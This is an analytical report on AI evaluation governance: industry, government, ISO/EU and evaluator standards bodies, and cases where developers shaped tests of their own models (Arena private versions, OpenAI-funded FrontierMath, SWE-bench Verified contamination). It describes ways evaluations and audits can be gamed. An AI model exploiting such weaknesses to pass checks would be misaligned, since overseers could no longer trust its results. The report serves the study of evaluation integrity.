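A company with a free choice can do well even if most auditors are strict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each auditor has an independent 30% chance of being lenient enough to pass a company's weak controls. If someone else assigns an auditor at random, the company passes 30% of the time. If it can sound out five auditors first, the chance that at least one of them would pass it is

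1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

The more auditors a company can choose from, the more likely it is that one of them is lenient, just as a weak model is more likely to pass a hard test if it gets more attempts. This can happen even if every auditor is honest and the company isn't looking for leniency. The company may pick the cheapest or quickest offer, which is likely to come from a firm that checks less.

Certification would help. If it cut the share of careless firms from 30% to 5%, a company that approached five auditors would have only about a 23% chance of finding a lenient one. That is lower than the 30% chance it would have had before certification if it could not choose its auditor.

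Some auditors want rules of this kind. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a "giant loophole" in the accord and asked who would audit the auditors. Another auditor argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would protect firms that do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't". Both have a commercial interest. Desai runs Schellman, which already offers accredited AI assessments, so a rule requiring accreditation would keep out some of her competitors. The argument about undercutting is still sound, because a company that wants a cheap pass has no reason to pay for a thorough audit.

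If the companies keep to both schedules, they will have hired their auditors by about the time the Authority can certify anyone. Its founders will then want a certification standard that their existing auditors can meet. The W3C's Editorial Review Board was in a similar position when it wrote HTML 3.2, because its members had already shipped the features they were choosing among. The January standards could have the same effect on testing, since the easiest first standard for the Authority to agree on would be whatever its founders' internal rules have in common.

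The board committee provides some protection against executives who might want to hide a bad report. Zuckerberg said the directors would "independently review the reports that come from the auditors" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*). But a director's legal duties are mainly to the company and its shareholders, and none of the five promises requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. A committee could therefore do its job well without the public learning anything from it.

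### The Frontier Model Forum

The developers already have an industry body for frontier safety, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. In their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they planned to use members' technical expertise to advance evaluations and benchmarks, and to build a public library of solutions to support industry best practices and standards.

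The Forum's founding role was therefore to support standards, whereas the Authority would set them and decide who could audit against them. This may be why its founders want a second organisation. A body that shares research among its members can do useful work without ever ruling against one of them, while a body that certifies auditors has to be able to turn some away. The same companies would be behind both, however, and the groups overlap a good deal:

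| Company | Founded the Forum | Planning the Authority | Signed the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | No | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |
| SpaceX (xAI) | No | No | Yes |

When the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers, only the three companies that appear in every column had described elicitation methods in their reports. Of the other five, Meta and xAI are covered by the accord, but DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, all Chinese companies, appear in none of the columns.

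### Who would control the standards

Nobody can say yet whether the developers have captured the Authority, because it has no rules. But the White House adviser David Sacks has already made that accusation about a separate proposal from Amodei, which he described as regulatory capture on 2 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Amodei wanted mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. He also suggested that the government should be able to block a model's training or release.

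Under Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, Sacks would have to show that these limits harm the public and that Anthropic deliberately sought them for its own benefit. His accusation is still a useful reminder that firms can capture a standards body by making its rules too strict as well as too weak. The four questions for any standards body help with both kinds of capture.

A working group set up by the three companies is planning the Authority, and its members have considered several well-known people as chief executive. A respected outsider could make the Authority more independent, but only if the companies can't easily dismiss that person or cut off funding. Even when the browser makers met near Chicago in 1995, W3C staff attended, and Berners-Lee had the final say over what the W3C published. The reports on the Authority mention no equivalent.

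The founders disagree in public, and it is too early to know whose preferences will prevail. When explaining how OpenAI's approach to safeguards differs from Anthropic's, Altman said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits (quoted in Austin, 2026, *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*). Amodei's proposals are much stricter. How the Authority resolves such differences will depend heavily on its voting rule.

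Suppose the three companies want a hacking test to allow 10, 20 and 50 attempts, and each would oppose any number higher than its own. If every member must agree, the test allows 10. If two of the three are enough, it allows 20. For a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one success is 40% with 10 attempts and 64% with 20. If the alarm line is 50%, the developer has to act under the two-of-three rule but can release the model under the unanimity rule, which in this case lets the most lenient company set the test.

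Outsiders have no published way to change the Authority's text, or even to read a draft. Austin objects that a handful of executives and officials are making these decisions in "backroom meetings", and argues that any resulting structure must be representative, transparent and accountable. She cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI. That is evidence that people want the government involved, but it doesn't show how they would judge a private body with good rules. The companies could answer part of her complaint fairly easily by publishing the founding rules in draft and replying to comments before adopting them. By contrast, the W3C announced HTML 3.2 before it had a public draft.

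Any company could also ignore the Authority or leave it. Meta can stay outside and still keep its promises under the accord, and a founding company that disliked a new test could go back to its own internal standard. The other two founders would then have to choose between keeping a strict standard that their rival ignored and weakening it to bring the rival back.

The government could make leaving harder by turning the standards into law. The accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, and the Authority's standards could become law too. That would give them legal force, which HTML never had. But if Congress adopted the text unchanged, choices that three companies had made in private, such as the number of attempts, would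 bind everyone else.

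## Who writes AI evaluation standards outside the developers?

Government institutes, international committees, experts appointed by the EU and evaluators have written rules for testing AI. The documents that came out quickly had either a small group of authors or someone who could settle the text without everyone's agreement. The European committee that needed broad agreement is running more than a year late. Of these rules, only the EU's are backed by law. Most of these groups still need developers' permission to test a model before its release.

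### The US and UK institutes

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of the US standards agency NIST that works on AI evaluation. It wrote NIST's January 2026 draft guidance on automated benchmarks (sets of questions or tasks that a program can score). The US government pays for the work, and CAISI decides the content of the guidance. NIST took public comments until 31 March and describes adoption as voluntary.

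Commenting was free, and people outside the industry took part. The *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) came from civil rights and civil society groups. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers reported their findings about how reliably AI agents work. Unlike the IETF, CAISI doesn't need its commenters to agree, so a large response is less likely to delay it, but the commenters also can't block anything.

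CAISI also helped write a report on better statistics for benchmark results, which NIST's *New Report* introduces. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST now tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that handle images as well as text. This should make the scores harder to inflate.

The UK government funds the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) to write guidance and run tests. In July 2026, UK AISI announced that NAAIMES, the network of ten governments' testing bodies, had finished its first best-practice document. UK AISI had also just released an Engineering Playbook for people who build and run evaluations.

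The NAAIMES document leaves out several of the hardest subjects: designing new evaluations, interpreting results and trying to break a model's safeguards. It also excludes tests of AI agents, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them, and it refers readers to NIST's draft and other sources for the rest. AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, is an agent test. So ten governments have agreed on how to run and report a fairly simple test, but not on which results should cause concern.

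Both institutes depend on developers for access to unreleased models and to versions without safeguards. *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists access first among the requirements for effective testing. Evaluators with poor access are more likely both to miss a dangerous ability and to report one that the model doesn't have.

A developer that withdrew access would harm the guidance too, because NIST's draft drew on the agency's experience of testing models with American companies. This gives the institutes a reason to stay on good terms with the firms they test. So far their guidance has given developers little to object to, since it is voluntary and the network's document specifies no test result that would delay a release. The relationship would be more strained if either institute proposed an action threshold.

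Neither institute is especially slow, then, but developers could make both much less useful by not giving them access to models before release. The institutes would keep their staff and could still test released models, as any customer can, but they could not find problems before the public gets the model.

### ISO and IEC's committee

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI called SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, which vote on its standards. Experts, many of them company employees, draft the standards, and their employers generally pay for their time.

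Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42. Employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. People who had worked in the committee told the Observatory it was almost entirely a Big Tech affair. The Observatory had no recent membership figures to check this against.

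SC 42's standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its work on AI, but it includes no tests of models. The European Commission found it unsuitable for the part of the EU's AI Act on quality management, because it addresses risks to the organisation, whereas the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights. Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects disabled applicants, and fixing it would cost more than the company expects to lose from complaints. A manager who considered only risks to the company could reasonably decide not to fix it.

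The committee has some guidance on testing AI, and NIST wants to add to it. NIST's *Outline* describes a "zero draft" of a testing standard. NIST would write this first version with public input, then submit it to the ISO and IEC process, where NIST would have no special influence. Starting from a full draft could save the committee time.

It also gives developers an early chance to shape the text. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) and pointed NIST to its own reports. These reports cover risk thresholds, tests of a model's abilities, safeguards and outside assessments, which is most of what a frontier evaluation standard would contain. If NIST used them, the developers' existing practices could end up in an international standard even if no developer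 sent anyone to SC 42. The reports might still be the best text available, since few others have tested as many frontier models.

Companies take part in SC 42, so it has avoided the IETF's problem with HTML, which was that companies stayed away. But their involvement may weaken the standards. One expert who sat on the committee told the Observatory that industry lobbying often turned proposed requirements into recommendations, because requirements cost companies money.

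### Europe's late standards

JTC 21 is the European counterpart of SC 42. CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations of national standards bodies, set it up in June 2021, and in May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards to support the AI Act. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) explains that the standards cover "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education or critical infrastructure. They won't specify how to test whether a frontier model can break into a network.

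Companies don't have to use the standards, but they have good reason to. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. A company that doesn't follow the standard has to prove compliance some other way.

Euronews (2025) reported that the standards were due by August 2025 and would slip to 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 in October 2025 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the latest drafts. Their new target was the last quarter of 2026. Even if they meet it, the work will have taken about three and a half years from the Commission's request, more than twice as long as HTML 2.0 took from its first circulated draft. The Commission must then review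 a standard before it can have its full legal effect, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

There are two explanations for the delay, as there were for the IETF's trouble with HTML. Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, cites the complexity of the subject, the lack of existing standards to draw on and the need for consensus in one of Europe's largest and most diverse committees. Corporate Europe Observatory puts more weight on a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001. Large American companies wanted JTC 21 to adopt it as the quality management standard, but others thought it didn't fit the Act, and the dispute held up work on that standard for over a year. Some of the people the Observatory interviewed suspected that companies wanted the delay so that the work would stay at ISO. They offered no direct evidence, and the companies might simply have preferred a single worldwide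 standard.

The remedy resembles the W3C's in 1996, when a small group took over from a large one, but this time there is a safeguard. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) explains in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) that anyone with a stake in the matter in a member country can comment on a draft standard during its public enquiry, without joining a standards body. ETUC also reported that JTC 21 had set strict time limits for dealing with comments. That should reduce the delay, though it leaves less time to answer a difficult objection.

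### Who sits on JTC 21?

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about one another. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged, or whom others described as members, and added a few from sources such as conference pages. In January 2025 it reported 143 names:

| Group | People | Share |
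|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together accounted for 78 people, or 55%. The Observatory grouped consultants with industry because consultants don't have to name their clients, and some insiders said large companies paid consultants to speak in countries where the companies had no office.

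In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission acknowledged that industry was still in the majority and argued that technical standards need industry's knowledge. It added that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts and that civil society was better represented there than in other product safety work.

A year later, the European Commission gave a different answer in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a private platform, so outsiders can't see how many people answered or who counted as independent.

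The two figures may conflict less than they seem to. If the consultants the Observatory counted called themselves independent in the questionnaire, only the 54 company employees would count as industry, which is 38% of the people it found. Both methods also have weaknesses. Consultants looking for clients have more reason than civil servants to advertise their membership on LinkedIn, and the questionnaire depended on who chose to reply.

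The Observatory's count isn't enough to settle the question. If JTC 21 had exactly 200 members, the search missed 57 of them, and the true share from companies and consultancies could have been anywhere from 39% (78/200) to about 68% ((78 + 57)/200).

Better evidence comes from the few national bodies that publish the membership of their AI committees. These committees also matter more, because national delegations, rather than the experts in the working groups, vote on the standards. The Observatory found that industry held more than half the places in France and Britain and 30 of 52 in the Netherlands. Civil society held 4% of the places in France and two of 89 in Britain. A large company can join the national body in every country where it has a branch. One expert recalled hearing people from seven countries make very similar points in a meeting, and later realising that they all had the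 same line manager.

Industry doesn't hold every important position, however. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on risk and quality management. It is one of four organisations that the EU funds to speak for small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. None of the four can vote. ETUC, which represents workers, receives about €366,000 a year on average for all its standards work, including AI.

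The Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that the process was too secretive. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration. The Ombudsman concluded that the Commission properly reviews the substance of the standards before approving them, but she suggested ways for it to press the standards bodies to be more open. The public cannot learn from the decision who wrote the standards.

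JTC 21 has been slow, and many companies have taken part in it. This fits Simcoe's finding that commercial participation delays internet standards, although one committee is weak evidence for a general rule. The delay could also make JTC 21 less relevant, because the Commission has considered issuing its own guidance to fill the gap.

### The EU code

The AI Act treats the most capable general-purpose models separately, through the Code of Practice that the EU published in July 2025. The Commission's AI Office organised the work, and chairs and vice-chairs led the drafting. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake and various academics. So, unlike the board behind HTML 3.2, the people responsible for the text didn't work for the companies it covered.

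Companies still had better access to the drafters than anyone else. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 written submissions. But according to Corporate Europe Observatory, only the model providers had dedicated workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs. In January 2025, the Observatory predicted that providers would do most of the work there. That was six months before the final text, so its account is evidence that companies had an opportunity to influence the code, but doesn't show what changes they obtained.

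The finished code does ask for things that cost developers money, such as access for evaluators and, with some exceptions, independent outside testing.

The chairs released a first draft in November 2024 and the final version about eight months later, half the time the IETF spent on HTML 2.0. Far more people took part than in the IETF's HTML group, so wide participation doesn't by itself make a standard slow. The chairs could listen to hundreds of people and then decide, whereas an IETF chair had to find rough consensus. The drawback is that participants have to trust the chairs, particularly when some chairs meet privately with the companies.

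A year later the EU was still working out who should count as a qualified outside evaluator. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence, planned for July 2026. The Commission's AI Office has since published a report on the workshop, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Until the EU settles the question, developers largely decide who is qualified.

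No company has to sign the code, but a developer gains less by staying away than Netscape or Microsoft did at the IETF. The AI Act still applies to companies that don't sign, and they have to show by other means that they comply. Of the standards writers discussed here, the EU is in the strongest position if developers refuse to cooperate.

### The AI Evaluator Forum

Evaluators have started to write standards for themselves. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations. Transluce's notice for the forum's public launch, *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists speakers from the evaluation group METR, the research organisation RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, along with a former acting director of CAISI.

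Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations. Transluce's *Governance* dates it to 4 December 2025 and calls it "a standard and checklist". Most of the argument about it concerns the evaluators' independence, the part of an evaluation standard that governments have been slowest to define.

The network followed it with an open letter in September 2026, after several developers' chief executives had called for "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks developers to use evaluators that:

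- no frontier AI company owns or governs;
- do no other significant business with such companies;
- accept no payment that depends on their findings;
- keep full control over what they publish.

The letter also asks each company to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them report where they disagree. That would make it harder for a developer to rely on a single lenient evaluator.

Philanthropists provide much of the members' money. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that most of the twelve members belong to a network that grew through donations from the effective altruism movement, whose funders worry about catastrophic risks from AI. He objects that some of these donors have ties to AI companies and that people move between the evaluators and the industry. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy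 and ethics. Bak-Coleman allows a few exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

These ties are worth disclosing, but they can bias reports in different directions. A donor who owns shares in a developer may want a favourable report, while one who fears catastrophe may want a harsh one. Someone who has worked at OpenAI may also know where to look for problems. Bak-Coleman calls it a crank's claim that AI is about to destroy humanity, so he was unlikely to think well of organisations that take the danger seriously.

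Bak-Coleman (2026) writes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's check on employment doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. An evaluator could be negotiating a job with a developer while testing its model. He adds that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a developer's competitor but doesn't clearly forbid the competitor from controlling them, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A new version of the standard could fix most of these gaps fairly easily.

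He also points out that evaluators may report leniently on a company so that it invites them back, which is much harder to fix. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year's access to a developer's models is worth $1 million to an evaluator in fees and grants. If a harsh report cuts the chance of another invitation from 90% to 60%, the evaluator loses $300,000 on average, even though no payment depended on the findings. A standard that evaluators write for themselves can't remove this pressure, because developers decide whom to invite.

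Others have proposed changing who pays evaluators and who chooses them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropy "unpredictable and insufficient" and suggests that developers pay into a common fund through the Frontier Model Forum. Evaluators would then depend less on any one company, though still on the companies as a group. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a separate organisation handle accreditation and funding. It argues that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by developers or by vendors they select. This is usually true, but AISI's work is an exception.

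The evaluators' network has the opposite strengths to JTC 21. Twelve organisations with similar aims can agree quickly, as the designers of PNG did, but nobody has to follow what they write, and developers could ignore it with few consequences. A law could change that. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. Any such law would need to define an independent evaluator, and AEF-1 is one of the few texts lawmakers could borrow from.

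| Author | Who drafts | Who decides | Who pays | Work on evaluation by December 2026 | Must anyone follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Its staff, after public comment | CAISI | US government | Draft benchmark guidance; statistics report | No |
| AISI | Its staff, some of it with other governments | AISI, or the network jointly | UK government | Engineering Playbook; joint guidance | No |
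| SC 42 | Experts, many from companies | National standards bodies | Mostly experts' employers | Some testing guidance; a management standard | No |
| JTC 21 | Experts, many from companies | National bodies; the Commission approves | Mostly experts' employers; some EU grants | Standards for high-risk systems, due by the end of 2026 | No, but following an approved standard counts as compliance |
| EU code | Chairs and vice-chairs | Chairs; the Commission endorses | EU | Rules on elicitation, access and outside evaluators | Signatories; others must meet the AI Act another way |
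| AI Evaluator Forum | Evaluators | Its members | Largely philanthropists | AEF-1; conditions for embedded evaluators | No |

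## What happens when developers influence the tests of their own models?

AI developers have tested many versions of a model in private and published one score, paid for a test and kept its answers, and chosen the questions for a test that their rivals also used. OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom says he was dismissed over how he communicated with an outside evaluator. How much this influence changed the results is often unclear. In some cases, developers have used their inside knowledge to expose a bad test or hold back a bad model.

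The three tests discussed here measure general ability, so developers wanted high scores. On a test of dangerous abilities, they would usually want low scores and could use the same methods to get them. For example, a company that can test 27 versions in private could publish only the lowest score.

### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now just called Arena, is a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a method of estimating ability from the results of paired contests. If one model leads another by *d* points, it should win this share of their contests, leaving out ties:

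1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 11 points less than 52%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed records of about two million contests. They found that Arena let some developers enter several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels, see the scores privately and publish only the version they preferred. For January to March 2025, just before Meta released Llama 4, they counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that handle images. Reka, a small company, had one, and the researchers found none from universities.

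The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on Arena's public leaderboard differed from the one it released, so anyone who chose Llama 4 because of its rank would have got a different model from the one ranked. In a statement that Willison quotes, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the version it entered to appeal to human voters. Arena then added the released version and tightened its policy.

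### How much private testing helps

Singh and colleagues give two inconsistent estimates of the gain. Their summary of the findings puts it at about 100 points for a developer that tests 10 versions, but their main text puts it at about 50 points for 20 versions. Arena's operators, then called LMArena, put it at only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers' simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width they had chosen themselves. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, adds that this choice entirely determined the result.

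The objection is correct. The best of 10 draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 20 about 1.9 and the best of 50 about 2.2. Dividing each claimed gain by the right multiple gives the spread between versions that it would require:

| Estimate | Versions tested | Gain in points | Standard deviation required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary | 10 | 100 | 65 |
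| Singh and colleagues, main text | 20 | 50 | 27 |
| LMArena | 50 | 11 | 5 |

The argument is about how much the scores of a developer's versions vary, whether from luck in the voting or because some versions are better than others. Singh and colleagues tried to measure both effects on the real leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

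LMArena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies, roughly 20 points each way, overlapped. That is true, but a developer that can choose its luckiest score benefits from this kind of error. LMArena's better answer was that the benefit fades once the public votes on the released model. New votes correct for luck, but not for real differences between versions. If the true scores of a developer's versions had a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 27 would be about 40 points above the average, and more votes wouldn't reduce that gap.

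LMArena saw this as good because it helps developers find their best models. That is reasonable if the version that wins the most votes is also the most useful, but Meta's customised entry shows that a developer can tailor a model to win votes.

Developers also get data from the contests. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all of Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they trained a model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. Models' ArenaHard scores generally track their Arena scores very closely, but a model trained on Arena's questions could be an exception.

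One dispute was mostly about definitions. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models' share and said the true share was 40.9%. The researchers' figure, 8.9% in their published text, covers only fully open-source models. Adding their 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

The researchers also had an interest in the outcome, which they disclosed. Several of them worked for Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of those models too rarely. LMArena replied that any developer could test privately, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

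### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, adopts one of them fully:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Arena gives private scores only to the developer |
| Limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit; Arena's capacity is the only constraint |
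| List every model that Arena retires | Adopted |
| Retire open and closed models in equal proportion | No such rule |
| Show models according to how uncertain their scores are | Usually equal chances, but more for new and leading models |

Arena did make two other useful changes. It now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. A developer that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, which should prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 confusion. But developers can still try many versions and choose the one that voters like best.

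Arena now has more to lose by annoying developers. It became a company in April 2025 and later began selling detailed evaluations to developers and other businesses. By June 2026 its annualised revenue had reached $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). There is no evidence that paying customers get better scores, but a strict limit on private testing would restrict some of Arena's customers.

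### Who paid for FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI, a research institute, announced it in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI said its new model o3 had scored just over 25%, when models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). Epoch didn't disclose that OpenAI had paid for the test until the day OpenAI announced o3's score.

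Epoch left out an important part of the arrangement even then. The following month, after a contractor complained online that the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role, Epoch gave a fuller account in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for 50 that Epoch was withholding. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

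OpenAI and Epoch share the blame for the secrecy. The contract barred Epoch from naming OpenAI publicly without its permission, which OpenAI gave only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, yet many of them never heard this. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised.

A developer that has a test's answers could train its model on them. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch relied on a verbal agreement with OpenAI about the data. One commenter on the contractor's post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, argued that a written promise would have created more legal risk for OpenAI if it broke its word. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said the company hadn't used the problems to guide o3's development at all. If that is true, OpenAI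 neither trained on the problems nor used them to choose between versions of the model, but outsiders had no way to check.

The 50 problems that Epoch held back were supposed to be a check. Besiroglu at first described them as if they were ready, but Epoch said in a fuller account that it was still finalising them, so they couldn't have confirmed the December score when OpenAI announced it. OpenAI would also see these problems, though not the solutions.

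Fifty problems are enough to catch heavy cheating but not a small advantage. A model that can solve 25% of such problems on average will usually score between about 13% and 37% on a set of 50, depending on luck. If a model scored 25% on the problems whose answers OpenAI had and 18% on the others, Epoch couldn't tell whether the answers had helped.

### Epoch's own test of o3

In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public. It scored about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had claimed (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*). This is one of the few direct comparisons between a developer's result and an independent one on the same test.

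However, it doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. Epoch noted that the two results might come from different sets of problems, an earlier one of 180 and a later one of 290. The models also differed. The ARC Prize Foundation tested o3 before its release and said every released version was smaller than the one it tested, according to Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use.

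These explanations are plausible, and they make the December score less useful. Customers couldn't use the model that had earned it, just as they couldn't use Meta's customised Llama 4.

FrontierMath also had errors unrelated to OpenAI's influence. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350. The errors had been in the main set for about 19 months. Keeping a test secret helps stop models from memorising the answers, but it also makes mistakes harder to find. Epoch had published only a dozen of the problems, so few people outside Epoch and OpenAI could have found the errors.

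### OpenAI and SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had even more control over SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, because it chose the questions. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, uses real faults that people reported in 12 open-source projects. The model has to write a fix, and automated checks test whether it works. OpenAI thought some tasks were impossible and made models look worse than they were. In 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. Other developers adopted the reduced set as a standard measure of programming ability.

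In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many of the checks reject correct answers. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers on each task. It found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

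- In 35.5%, the checks required details that the task description hadn't mentioned, such as a particular name for a function.
- In 18.8%, the checks tested for extra features that nobody had asked the model to add.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

That comes to 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the test. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, which left very little room for honest improvement.

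The second reason is contamination, meaning that models had seen test questions or answers during training. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that it considered almost impossible. It then used GPT-5 to question three models over up to 15 turns and find out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Claude also reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

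This case counts both for and against letting developers write tests. OpenAI had an interest in removing tasks that made its models look bad, and its audit examined only tasks that o3 often failed, so it would have missed checks lax enough to pass wrong answers. But the contamination finding reflected badly on OpenAI's own model as well as its rivals', and few outsiders could have paid for such a thorough audit. Epoch AI, which runs the test independently, also labels it as flawed in its *SWE-bench Verified*.

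Like Google when it retired its Octane speed test, OpenAI gave up the test after scores had started to level off, so it lost little. It recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and promised to invest in tests with privately written questions. Those should leak less, but outsiders will find them harder to audit.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

A developer can affect an evaluation by deciding what its employees may tell evaluators, who learn a lot about a model from the people who work on it. On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established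 company procedures".

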